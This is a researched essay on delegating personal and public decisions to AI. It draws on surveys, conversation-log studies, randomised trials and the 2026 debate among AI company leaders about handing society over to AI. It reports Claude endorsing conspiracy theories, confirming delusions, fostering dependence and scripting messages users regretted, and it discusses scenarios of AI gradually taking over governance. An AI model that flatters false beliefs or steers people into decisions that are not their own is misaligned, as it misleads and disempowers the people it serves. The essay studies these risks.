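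In a survey question, the word "decisions" can refer to getting help with a choice or to handing it over. On 21 November 2024, YouGov (2024) asked 5,007 American adults what impact it would have on their lives if they let a chatbot "help make your decisions". In the same poll, YouGov asked where in life they would feel most comfortable "delegating decisions" to one. Someone who wants a second opinion about a sofa can answer the first question positively without wanting to delegate anything.

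Small differences between questions matter too. In June 2026, about 25% of YouGov's respondents said they would definitely or probably let AI decide, without human oversight, whether they got a mortgage or loan. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), fewer than one in ten would let it make the final call on loans without human supervision. Rutgers' phrase "the final call" sounds more drastic than YouGov's wording, and YouGov's figure includes people who said "probably". Both questions are about decisions a bank makes about its customers, so neither figure measures whether people would hand over a choice of their own.

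In 2023, the software company Oracle reported that 70% of business leaders would prefer to have a robot make their decisions. The survey was about how overwhelmed people feel by data and decisions, and Oracle sells software meant to help with both. A tired manager who says she would prefer a robot may mean only that she would like fewer decisions to make.

Another ambiguity is how much of life a question covers. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents considered one task at a time, so we can't tell from the 15% of answers that handed over "the entire amount" how many people would hand over everything. At most 10% of respondents gave that answer in all nine areas, because only 10% gave it for mental health, and possibly nobody did. Ruth might happily let an AI handle her messages, budget, commute and meals, but be appalled if a pollster asked whether it should run her life.

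Respondents also have to guess how good the AI is. Wheeler and colleagues told them to suppose that it could do the task completely, which doesn't mean it would do it well. The strong effect of trust suggests that many respondents were thinking about mistakes, and YouGov's phrase "without human review or oversight" probably brings mistakes to mind too. None of these questions describes an AI that is always right, so people who refuse may want to choose for themselves, fear mistakes, or both.

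### What a hypothetical answer is worth

Answers to hypothetical questions are most useful for comparing tasks. Wheeler and colleagues asked the same people the same question about each area, so differences in wording or respondents cannot explain why travel scored so much higher than mental health. Any single score is much less reliable on its own.

Surveys that ask about hypothetical decisions can get the direction of a preference right but fall well short of its size. In Hüholt and Szech's charity experiment, people delegated to the AI about 5 percentage points more often than to a person when the decision was hypothetical, and about 14 points more often when it was real.

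People also change their minds about what they would never do. In YouGov's *AI and Employment* (April 2024), 16% of Americans had asked AI for health advice and 44% wouldn't consider it. About a year later, in YouGov's *AI Uses*, 24% had asked and 39% wouldn't consider it. The two polls questioned different people, but some who had ruled it out had probably tried it by then. Wheeler and colleagues likewise expect that preferences may change once people experience an agent's real errors and benefits.

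Surveys probably understate how much people want to avoid the effort of making a decision. Dykstra and colleagues found that people gave up choices more often when keeping them meant having to think. Answering a survey doesn't take that effort. Ruth might sincerely say, before comparing any rents, that she would decide about Aberdeen herself, and still let the system choose after four evenings of spreadsheets.

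## Records of AI use, and whether people fare better when they follow advice

If Ruth's four evenings of spreadsheets end with her typing "just tell me what to do" into a chatbot, no survey will record that, but the company that runs the chatbot may. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed records of 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

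### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded and summarised the rest, and software then grouped similar summaries. The user phrases that Sharma and colleagues report therefore illustrate what people in a group typed and aren't exact quotations.

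The model graded disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to false beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or acts against their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might lead him to believe that the forest is scrubland. He might know that it contains endangered species but adopt the view that the economy matters more, which isn't what he really thinks. Or he might know about the species and care about them, but let the system write a public comment for him that leaves out his concern.

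They measured the potential for these things because a transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are. The grades for the two upper levels were roughly as follows:

| Risk | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude backs a questionable belief or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user hands over moral judgement systematically |
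| Acts against the user's values | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The bottom row measures how much a user hands over, and a user can hand over a great deal without acting against her values. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not disempowering in itself. The grade is therefore a poor measure of harm, but it shows fairly directly how often people let Claude make personal decisions.

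The grades are also approximate. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's grade, but there are only four levels, so a conversation that a person would call moderate could count as severe.

### How often it happens

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

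The order changes if moderate cases are included. The researchers grouped 13,172 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of acts against the user's values, compared with 7,883 for value judgements and 7,200 for false beliefs. Regularly asking Claude what to do seems to be more common than regularly getting false information from it.

Software development made up about 40% of the conversations in these averages, and fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe risk of any kind. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. If Ruth asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet, the average is roughly right for her, but if she asks whether to leave her partner, the relevant rate is closer to one in twelve.

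Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps those for longer. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Conversations on the riskiest topics became more common, but that can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also went up within those topics.

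Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise took several months, so new models can't fully explain it either. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Better models may also have given users fewer obvious mistakes to complain about, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. The trend is therefore weak evidence that people are becoming more eager to hand over their decisions.

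### Scripts for other people

In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages for them. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it wrote whole messages, emojis included, and told users when to send them. Users appeared to send the text with little or no change, then came straight back for the next instruction. Ready-made scripts like these were the most common way users handed over an action to Claude. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by work and careers.

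The users still had to press send, so strictly speaking they were deferring to recommendations rather than delegating. By the eightieth message, this distinction hardly matters to the recipient, whose impression of the user comes mostly from Claude's writing.

It matters more whether the messages say what the user means. Nearly the same transcript could come from a shy man who had known for weeks what he wanted to tell someone and needed help only with the words, or from a man who was sending declarations of love because Claude wrote them and they sounded good.

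### "Master"

Some users addressed Claude as "Master", called themselves its servant or its dog, and asked its permission for routine decisions. They deferred to it about relationships and money, and said it knew best.

Few users called Claude their master. Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations in which users seemed to treat Claude as an authority, and the most common role was an expert or mentor. The next most common group was classifier errors, in which Claude was the servant and had to call the user "Master". Users who called Claude their master came next, in fewer than one conversation in 2,700. Some of those conversations were role play, and some were technical ones with comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in the code.

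Sharma and colleagues say that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority, and they don't want to treat this as an illness. A person who spends an evening playing a servant, for example, may be doing what she wants. The researchers worry about people who give up authority without understanding the risks.

The conversations about dependence are more troubling, whether or not users give Claude a special name. Users asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's support from other people had collapsed. Someone in that position may turn to Claude because she needs help and it is available at any hour, not because she wants a machine to run her life.

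### High ratings and later regret

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. This was true of all three kinds of risk and consistent across subjects.

Some users regretted following the AI's advice. In the December sample, 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. One group of about 50 users had sent lovers, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, felt that the message hadn't really come from them, and wished they had trusted their own intuition. Some recipients blocked or rejected them. Among rated conversations, those with these signs got clearly worse ratings than average.

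Signs that a user had adopted a false belief were more common, appearing in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Some of these users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Most expressed no regret, because they still believed the theories, and conversations like theirs still had above-average ratings.

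Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the high ratings. Approval given in the moment may be a bad guide to what people want in the long run. Or the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

The second explanation doesn't fit the false beliefs very well. In most of those conversations, the user proposed something and Claude enthusiastically agreed. A man who wants to hear that his neighbours are spying on him is looking for support for what he already thinks, rather than for someone wiser to defer to.

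For scripts and moral verdicts, both explanations are possible. The poor ratings from people who regretted their messages seem to support the first, but this evidence is nearly circular, because the researchers found those cases partly by looking for regret, and someone who has just told Claude that it ruined her relationship is unlikely to rate it well. The ratings show that people can stop approving once they see the results, but not how often this happens.

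To test whether the wish to defer lasts, researchers could ask the same users six months later, when they know how things turned out, whether they would hand over the decision again. Nobody has done that with these users. The answers might also be mixed, since someone could be glad that the AI wrote the message for them and still hate what it wrote.

If the first explanation is right, training a model on users' ratings could make it more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training in place of human judges. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and looked at which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring replies had little effect on how common disempowering ones were, so the preference model neither reproduced the users' preference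 for them nor counteracted it.

Transcripts have other gaps that better grading wouldn't fill. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone from one week to the next. If a user regretted a message or was delighted with the result but never told Claude, the transcripts don't show it. They also don't show what the same people would have written without help, which might have been worse.

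### Advice from a chatbot, three weeks later

Researchers can find out more by randomly assigning people to conversations and asking them afterwards how they are. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute did this with a broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults, each of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Eight groups discussed a health, career or relationship problem with versions of the chatbot that differed in their instructions and in how much information they had about the participant. A ninth group talked about hobbies.

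Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered follow-up questions. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Giving the chatbot personal details raised that figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Of those who had talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, which suggests that people often try what a chatbot suggests, whatever the subject.

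Luettgau and colleagues were struck that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as other advice. They had a model grade the stakes by how consequential, time-consuming and hard to undo the main piece of advice was. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they did what the chatbot suggested. But most participants brought fairly minor problems, and nobody checked whether they had done what they said. They may also have weighed the advice first rather than deferring to it.

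People who received advice felt no better afterwards than people who chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and other things into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the second survey, the difference had disappeared.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it. But this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so the difference may be due more to the people than to the advice. Someone who is ready to make changes in her life is likely to act on suggestions and also likely to feel better in three weeks.

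The comparison group also spent 20 minutes with a friendly chatbot that gave them suggestions, so the trial can't show whether AI advice is better than a friend's advice or none at all. The researchers also blocked any reply that a filter judged harmful, and without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. It would also be surprising if one short conversation about a difficult boss had a lasting effect on how well someone sleeps.

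The trial therefore doesn't support the argument that people should defer to AI because their lives will go better. It doesn't refute it either, because the argument depends on the adviser having a proven record, and GPT-4o had none in the matters people brought to it.

### More than one conversation

A trial that Soh and colleagues published in 2026 did include people who had no chatbot. According to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, which analyses the trial's data, the participants were first students and then a national online sample. They spent four days thinking about their careers, either by talking to GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked to GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans.

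Whether that was bad for them depends on the plans. A student who has drifted towards law because her father is a lawyer may be better off with some doubts. If Ruth had already decided on Aberdeen for good reasons, a week of doubts would only make her miserable.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined the effects of repeated chatbot use. For five days, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a chatbot. The chatbot had no record of earlier sessions for one group, had access to the earlier conversations for another, and had a summary of a long survey about the participant for a third.

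In all three groups, people became more willing to act on the chatbot's advice over the week. Those with a personalised chatbot were less willing than the others on the first day, though in the British trial personal details had made people slightly more likely to follow advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it appears to know someone before they have got to know it. This can't fully explain the result, because the memory of the chatbot that had one was still empty on the first day.

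By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Those whose chatbot had a memory or knew nothing about them had become less comfortable asking other people. Those with the survey-based chatbot had not become less comfortable asking friends and experts.

These were only ratings after a week of paid conversations, and the people may have gone on asking their friends for advice as before. If they stopped, they would lose their friends' judgment as well as their company. For example, Ruth's sister might think the chatbot's plan for Aberdeen is mad, but Ruth won't hear that if she no longer asks her.

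The three groups did not differ in how much they regretted what they had shared or decided, or in how confident they were in their ability to cope. Personalising the chatbot therefore made no difference to either, but the study can't show whether a week of AI advice affects regret or confidence, because everyone in it used a chatbot.

### A coin toss about quitting a job

None of these trials randomly assigned people to make a big change, such as moving from Leeds to Aberdeen, or to stay as they were. An experiment that began in 2013 came close, though it used no AI. For *Heads or Tails* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people stuck on a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. In about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up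 with a partner and 762 about moving.

Although the coin toss wasn't binding, about 63% of people had followed the result after two months, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For important decisions, the figure was 56%. The toss made no difference for people deciding whether to move, as Ruth is.

People who had made an important change were about one point happier, on a ten-point scale, than people who had not. That could be because the people who changed were different to begin with. But the coin had divided people into two groups at random, so Levitt could compare everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails. He then had to allow for the fact that most people would have done the same thing whatever the coin said:

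effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Suppose people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who got tails, and ended up 0.2 points happier on average. If the coin affected happiness only by getting people to change, the whole 0.2-point difference came from the 11% who changed because of the coin, so they gained an average of about 0.2 ÷ 0.11 = 1.8 points each.

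For important decisions, Levitt estimated a very large gain in happiness after six months, about one standard deviation, but found no clear effect after two months. Quitting a job and breaking up both seemed to make people much happier by six months. The journal version (Levitt 2020) also reports that people assigned to change by the coin toss were more satisfied with their decisions and more likely to say they would decide the same way again.

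His participants were unusual. Many came through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, they tended to be young, male and well educated, and all were willing to consult a coin about their lives. Many never answered the later surveys, and only 8,159 responses came in at six months. Some participants had named a friend who could report on them, so Levitt could check who was missing. Among people whose friends said they had followed the coin, 86% answered the first survey, compared with 80% of those whose friends said they hadn't. He estimates that this difference in response rates accounts for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence. He found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply, which would have been a worse problem for the happiness result.

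Levitt's experiment can't show that people are better off when something else decides for them. Everyone tossed the coin, so any relief from letting it decide could follow tails as well as heads, and comparing the two groups mostly cancels it out. Levitt measured the benefit of making a change over staying put. People who can't decide whether to leave a job have apparently, on average, already waited too long, and they could get the same benefit by deciding for themselves to leave. An AI system that cautiously told all of them to stay would serve them worse than the coin, which told half of them to leave.

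### Parents who chose and parents who did not

The relief is easier to see when there is no good outcome to hope for. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died in intensive care after doctors withdrew life support. The parents had made that decision in the nine American cases, and the doctors had made it in the ten French cases.

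The American parents often spoke of guilt. One mother said she felt that she had "played a part in an execution", and another kept asking herself what would have happened if the ventilator had stayed on. None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most seemed to be coping better. One said that nobody could have done anything and that she had never blamed herself.

Nineteen interviews can't establish why. Botti and colleagues point out that the American hospital changed its medical teams more often and gave families less emotional support. French parents may also trust doctors more. The researchers therefore ran three experiments, in which students at Cornell University imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage. Some had to choose whether to continue her treatment, and others read that the doctors had chosen. The students then rated how bad they felt,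 from 1 to 9.

| What the doctors did | Bad feeling when the parent chose | Bad feeling when the doctors chose |
|---|---|---|
| Explained both options, and withdrew treatment if the choice was theirs | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| Withdrew treatment without mentioning an alternative | – | 7.53 |
| Explained both options, and continued treatment if the choice was theirs | 6.97 | 6.25 |
| Explained both options in a repeat of the first experiment | 7.42 | 6.40 |
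| Added that nothing else could be done except withdraw treatment | 6.81 | 6.89 |

The students who chose felt worse than those who didn't. Botti and colleagues think this was because those students felt they had caused what happened. Doubt can't have been the main reason, since the students who chose were more confident that the decision was right. In the second experiment, even students who would have chosen differently felt better when the doctors chose.

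People's relief depended on what the doctors told them. Students who were not told there was an alternative felt as bad as those who had to choose. The French parents, even those who were glad not to decide, also wanted to know what was happening to their babies.

In the last experiment, the gap disappeared when the doctors said nothing else could be done. Botti and colleagues take this to mean that a firm medical opinion eases some of the burden on parents who choose. That probably explains part of the change, but nearly half of it came from the other students, who felt worse when the doctors spoke so firmly.

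People can be better off without a choice and still be unwilling to give it up. In the first experiment, students who had to choose rated how much they liked having the decision at only 1.6 out of 9, yet they rated their preference for the doctors to have decided at just 2.7. Students whose doctors had decided and explained both options were more interested in switching, rating their wish to take the decision back at 4.8. Several of the French parents were similarly torn.

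### When it helps to be spared a choice

Botti and colleagues offer a reason why tragic choices differ from ordinary ones. People usually come to like something better because they chose it. They notice its good points, forget the alternatives and persuade themselves that they picked well. This mild form of adaptive preference makes the result easier to live with. A parent can't do this with the death of a child, so she feels the guilt of having chosen without the usual comfort.

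If that is right, being spared a choice helps most when every option is terrible, someone has to choose, and the person would blame herself whichever she picked. It also seems to require a decider she trusts, who tells her what the options were. Doctors filled that role for the French parents and the Cornell students. Nobody has run the same experiment with an AI system, and letting one decide might not help as much, because a parent who did so could easily blame herself for having asked it.

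Being spared a choice probably helps much less when the person has to carry out the decision for months or years. The parents had nothing more to do once the doctors had withdrawn treatment. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages had to continue or try to repair their relationships with the recipients. Ruth would have to keep working at the firm in Aberdeen, and when the job is going badly, it may help her to remember why she wanted it.

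Ruth could also probably learn to like either option. If the AI system chooses, it will spare her an unpleasant week, but she may lose some of the satisfaction of having picked the place herself. If she is stuck, as Levitt's participants were, she may need a push more than she needs someone to decide for her. Her sister could give her that push by pointing out that Ruth has been talking for three years about leaving Leeds, and Ruth could then write to the firm herself.

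## Decisions that belong to a whole society

Suppose a local council lets an AI system decide which elderly residents get a carer at home, and for how many hours a week. Ruth's mother, who needs help getting dressed, is one of those residents. Ruth has come to trust these systems and thinks this is a good idea, but her mother doesn't.

### Consenting for other people

Ruth couldn't consent to this on her mother's behalf even if nine residents in ten agreed with her. That doesn't settle the matter, because public decisions always bind some people who oppose them. Someone who voted against a tax still has to pay it. But people who lose a vote can usually campaign for a different result next time, which is partly why they accept losing. An irreversible arrangement would take that chance away from the losers, from winners who changed their minds, and from people born after the vote.

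A system that decides for a whole society is also harder to leave. Ruth can drop a bad assistant in an afternoon, but her mother could escape the council's system only by moving house. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Mill's point about slavery contracts applies here too, since staying is poor evidence of contentment when leaving is so hard, and would be no evidence at all if one system governed everywhere.

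A society might also come to be governed by machines without ever deciding to. In remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a future in which "the models kind of accidentally take over the world." In his scenario, nobody means any harm, but leaders come to rely on systems they can't understand. Each official may have a good reason to start following a better adviser, but many sensible private decisions to delegate don't amount to a public decision that machines should govern.

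### Slater's Landru

Joe Slater, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, considers a society that does make that decision. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025), he starts from Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected politicians with citizens chosen by lot. About 300 of them would make the laws on a single subject, such as farming or defence, for three years at a time. Guerrero thinks rich interests would find them harder to buy than politicians, so their laws would be better and closer to what the public wants. Slater points out that a similar argument could support a machine:

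1. A society should make its laws by whatever method best follows public opinion and governs well.
2. An AI system could do both better than politicians or randomly chosen citizens.
3. So a society that had such a system should let it make the laws.

Slater calls his imaginary system Landru, after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*. Landru studies surveys and social media and proposes policies that people generally agree are far better than the politicians' own. Politicians start to adopt them. Eventually one politician goes against Landru's guidance, with bad results, and the angry public votes in a referendum to let Landru make all policy from then on.

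Slater grants the second step for the sake of argument but rejects the first, which he says Guerrero doesn't fully endorse either. He thinks good laws that match public opinion can still lack authorisation. If an assistant orders new office furniture without asking, her employer could reasonably feel wronged, even if he would have asked her to order the same furniture the next day. If he had told her to decide such things herself, she wouldn't have wronged him, but Slater thinks the employer might still feel that something was missing. The citizens who voted for Landru are like the employer who let his assistant decide.

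Slater argues that Landru's citizens lack autonomy as a group. He borrows Ben Colburn's account, in which autonomous people decide what is valuable and make decisions that leave them responsible for how their lives go. Landru's citizens didn't choose their laws, even though these may be exactly the laws they would have chosen. Slater concludes that the public must authorise its laws regularly, and must know enough about them to be answerable for the results. He would let Landru draft laws if it could explain them and the public then had a say. Not everyone would have to understand the explanation, as long as some citizens did and passed it on.

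Landru's supporters can answer that the public did authorise it and could keep the power to dismiss it. Slater raises this reply himself, imagining a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. He accepts that if such votes were enough, Landru's rule would presumably be acceptable, but he doesn't say how often they would have to happen. Fifty years is surely too long, because many people would get only one such vote in their lives. A vote every four years would be more like a general election, where voters also choose someone to make thousands of decisions for them, and Slater counts that as a form of authorisation. Parties offer rival programmes, whereas a vote on Landru offers only yes or no, but a country could fix that by letting voters choose between several systems with different published priorities. If those systems also explained their laws, it is hard to see what Slater could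 still object to.

The practical problem with this reply is more serious. Voters can vote out a government because another is ready to take over. After thirty years of rule by Landru, there might be nobody left who could write a budget. And if Landru were powerful enough to ignore the result, the vote would not reduce the domination that worries Sparrow.

Slater's argument moves rather quickly from individuals to groups. If Ruth's mother votes against the care system and loses, the town has authorised the system but she hasn't, and it isn't obvious that her life is any more her own than if Landru had imposed it. Perhaps she values having had the same say as everyone else more than being one of the policy's authors. Slater also doesn't show how much weight autonomy should have against better results. Raz's independence condition raises the same question for one person, and a society could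 sensibly answer it differently for abortion law and the timing of traffic lights.

### Trusting the tax office and losing control of it

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how people react when a government hands work to AI. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data, and analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions, one about taxes, one about welfare benefits and one about bail decisions. The researchers randomly chose each description from five versions.

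In the first version, officials do most of the work. In the second, an AI system does it faster and more cheaply. The other three repeat the second and add a problem that the researchers took from economists' work on delegation. In the tax descriptions, the problems are as follows:

- Dependency: the tax office has laid off so many auditors that nobody can find the cause when the system makes errors, and going back would hardly be possible.
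- Contestability: a human officially signs every assessment but has no time to read it, and the AI also handles the first round of objections.
- Assessability: the manufacturer won't reveal how the system decides, and the system gives no reasons for its decisions.

Participants then rated how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that people like them were losing control. Average trust was 3.21 on a seven-point scale when officials did the work and 3.71 when the AI did it without any of these problems. But participants also felt a greater loss of control when the AI did the work.

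| What participants read | Felt loss of control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it faster and more cheaply | About 4.5 |
| The same, with dependency | 5.43 |
| The same, with low contestability | 5.36 |
| The same, with low assessability | 5.43 |

Reading about any of the three problems also lowered trust below the level for officials, even though participants had just read about the benefits. About two thirds of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

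A faster human office might have produced the same half-point rise in trust. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government could make "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that the AI was quick, while the description of the officials mentioned delays and careless mistakes. Wuttke and colleagues also didn't vary how efficient the AI was, so their results don't show that trust would keep rising as the AI became more efficient.

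The large rise in participants' sense of lost control has a similar weakness. The description of low contestability in the tax office mentions an "anonymous machine", and one of the control questions was whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affect people's lives. The researchers also never described human officials who kept their criteria secret or ignored appeals, and participants might have disliked them just as much.

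The smaller rise, from 4.14 to about 4.5, is more interesting because those participants had read only good things about the AI. People can apparently trust a government more while feeling that they have less say in it. So even if a council found that its residents were satisfied with its care system, it wouldn't know whether they were willing to be governed this way. Wuttke and colleagues fear that early gains will lead governments to use AI more widely, and that people will see the problems only once it is hard to go back. They call this "failure by success". Their experiment is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because they didn't follow anyone over time.

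### The dispute of November 2026

When leaders of AI companies began arguing publicly about this, they were discussing systems far more capable than one that checks tax returns. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. He said people agreed that this was inevitable, not that it was good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Altman wrote in early November that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this should limit AI progress (Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society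 to AI".

Three days later the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and "some employees" could mean a dozen people or a thousand. According to the reasoning she described, people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, if an AI could prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to let it do so would be irrational or even unethical.

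Mills linked this view to earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive:

- In February 2026 he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
- The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he said that AI systems could lead research projects and give orders to humans.
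- In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans, perhaps using standards derived from human values.

She also reported that he had said people would in many cases want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

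Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which may be faster than democracy but isn't worth the loss of self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

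Amodei's main complaint was that the article confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task. He called the first "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). He thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to do tasks such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software, but he would consider limits where automation eliminated too many jobs or let AI build its own successors with too little supervision.

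This distinction answers some of the quotations. A person can let a car drive itself without letting it decide where roads should go, just as Ruth can hand over the choice of means and keep the choice of ends. The distinction is harder to apply to an AI that distributes a society's resources, because that is much of what governments do. Amodei had suggested such an AI only as one possibility, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Many public decisions also fit both sides of his distinction. A system that assesses bail applications completes a task, but the people it keeps in jail would say that it also governs them.

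### Slogans and published rules

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond slogans on 30 November, when they proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. In September, Amodei had called for slowing AI development and Altman had agreed, so the two companies' positions are closer than the quarrel suggests.

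The rules they publish for their assistants are also fairly similar. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said she wants to learn should get one. In the October 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to help users make their own best decisions without manipulating them, and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

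These rules would protect Ruth if she asked for advice about Aberdeen, provided the models follow them. They do less for her mother, who isn't the user of the council's system. Anthropic's constitution does address society as a whole and urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that nobody could take back. But each company wrote its own rules and can rewrite them.

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the companies' talk of democracy fails when it comes to decisions that belong to a whole society. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he describes how Anthropic helped bring together about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to Claude's constitution, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build such systems at all. He also quotes Amodei as saying that representative governments could have input into the constitution, but not yet,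 because legislatures are so slow.

Slater requires authorisation to be regular and informed, which would support Lovely if the decision to build superintelligence belongs to the public. Companies can reply that nobody voted on the car or the internet before they were invented, and that legislatures regulated both later. That reply is reasonable for a technology that people can still regulate once it exists, but not for one that might escape their control.

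### The Pope on responsibility

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them. He also said that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put principles it already knows into practice.

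Oversight can mean very little, as in the imaginary tax office where an official signs assessments without reading them. That official would be convenient to blame, but he couldn't really answer for the decisions. Oversight also can't always require a person to approve each decision, because a self-driving car has to brake before anyone could do so. The people who tested the car and allowed it on the road can still be responsible for it. The Pope's demand is therefore compatible with some of the automation Amodei favours, but it would be hard to reconcile with weapons that choose their own targets.

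### What they disagree about

The positions give different weight to welfare, self-government and responsibility, and each depends on a factual claim that someone could dispute.

| Position | What it puts first | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees in Mills's report | Welfare, once AI is clearly better | AI can prove itself better at public decisions, and a handover can be safe |
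| Amodei | Self-government in politics, but often welfare in particular tasks | People can automate the tasks and still control the government |
| Altman and Wang | Self-government | Rival companies and countries can agree on limits and keep to them |
| Leo XIV | Responsibility, above all for life, freedom and force | Human overseers can understand and stop what they oversee |
| Slater | Self-government alongside good results, with responsibility as part of it | AI can explain its proposals well enough for the public to judge them |
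| Lovely | Self-government, including whether to build the technology | The public could still stop it |

Altman comes closest to saying how much self-government is worth to people. He said that offering them a cure for cancer in exchange for all their "agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch". He was talking about what people would accept, and a parent whose child had cancer might accept that offer, but they would be accepting it for everyone else too.

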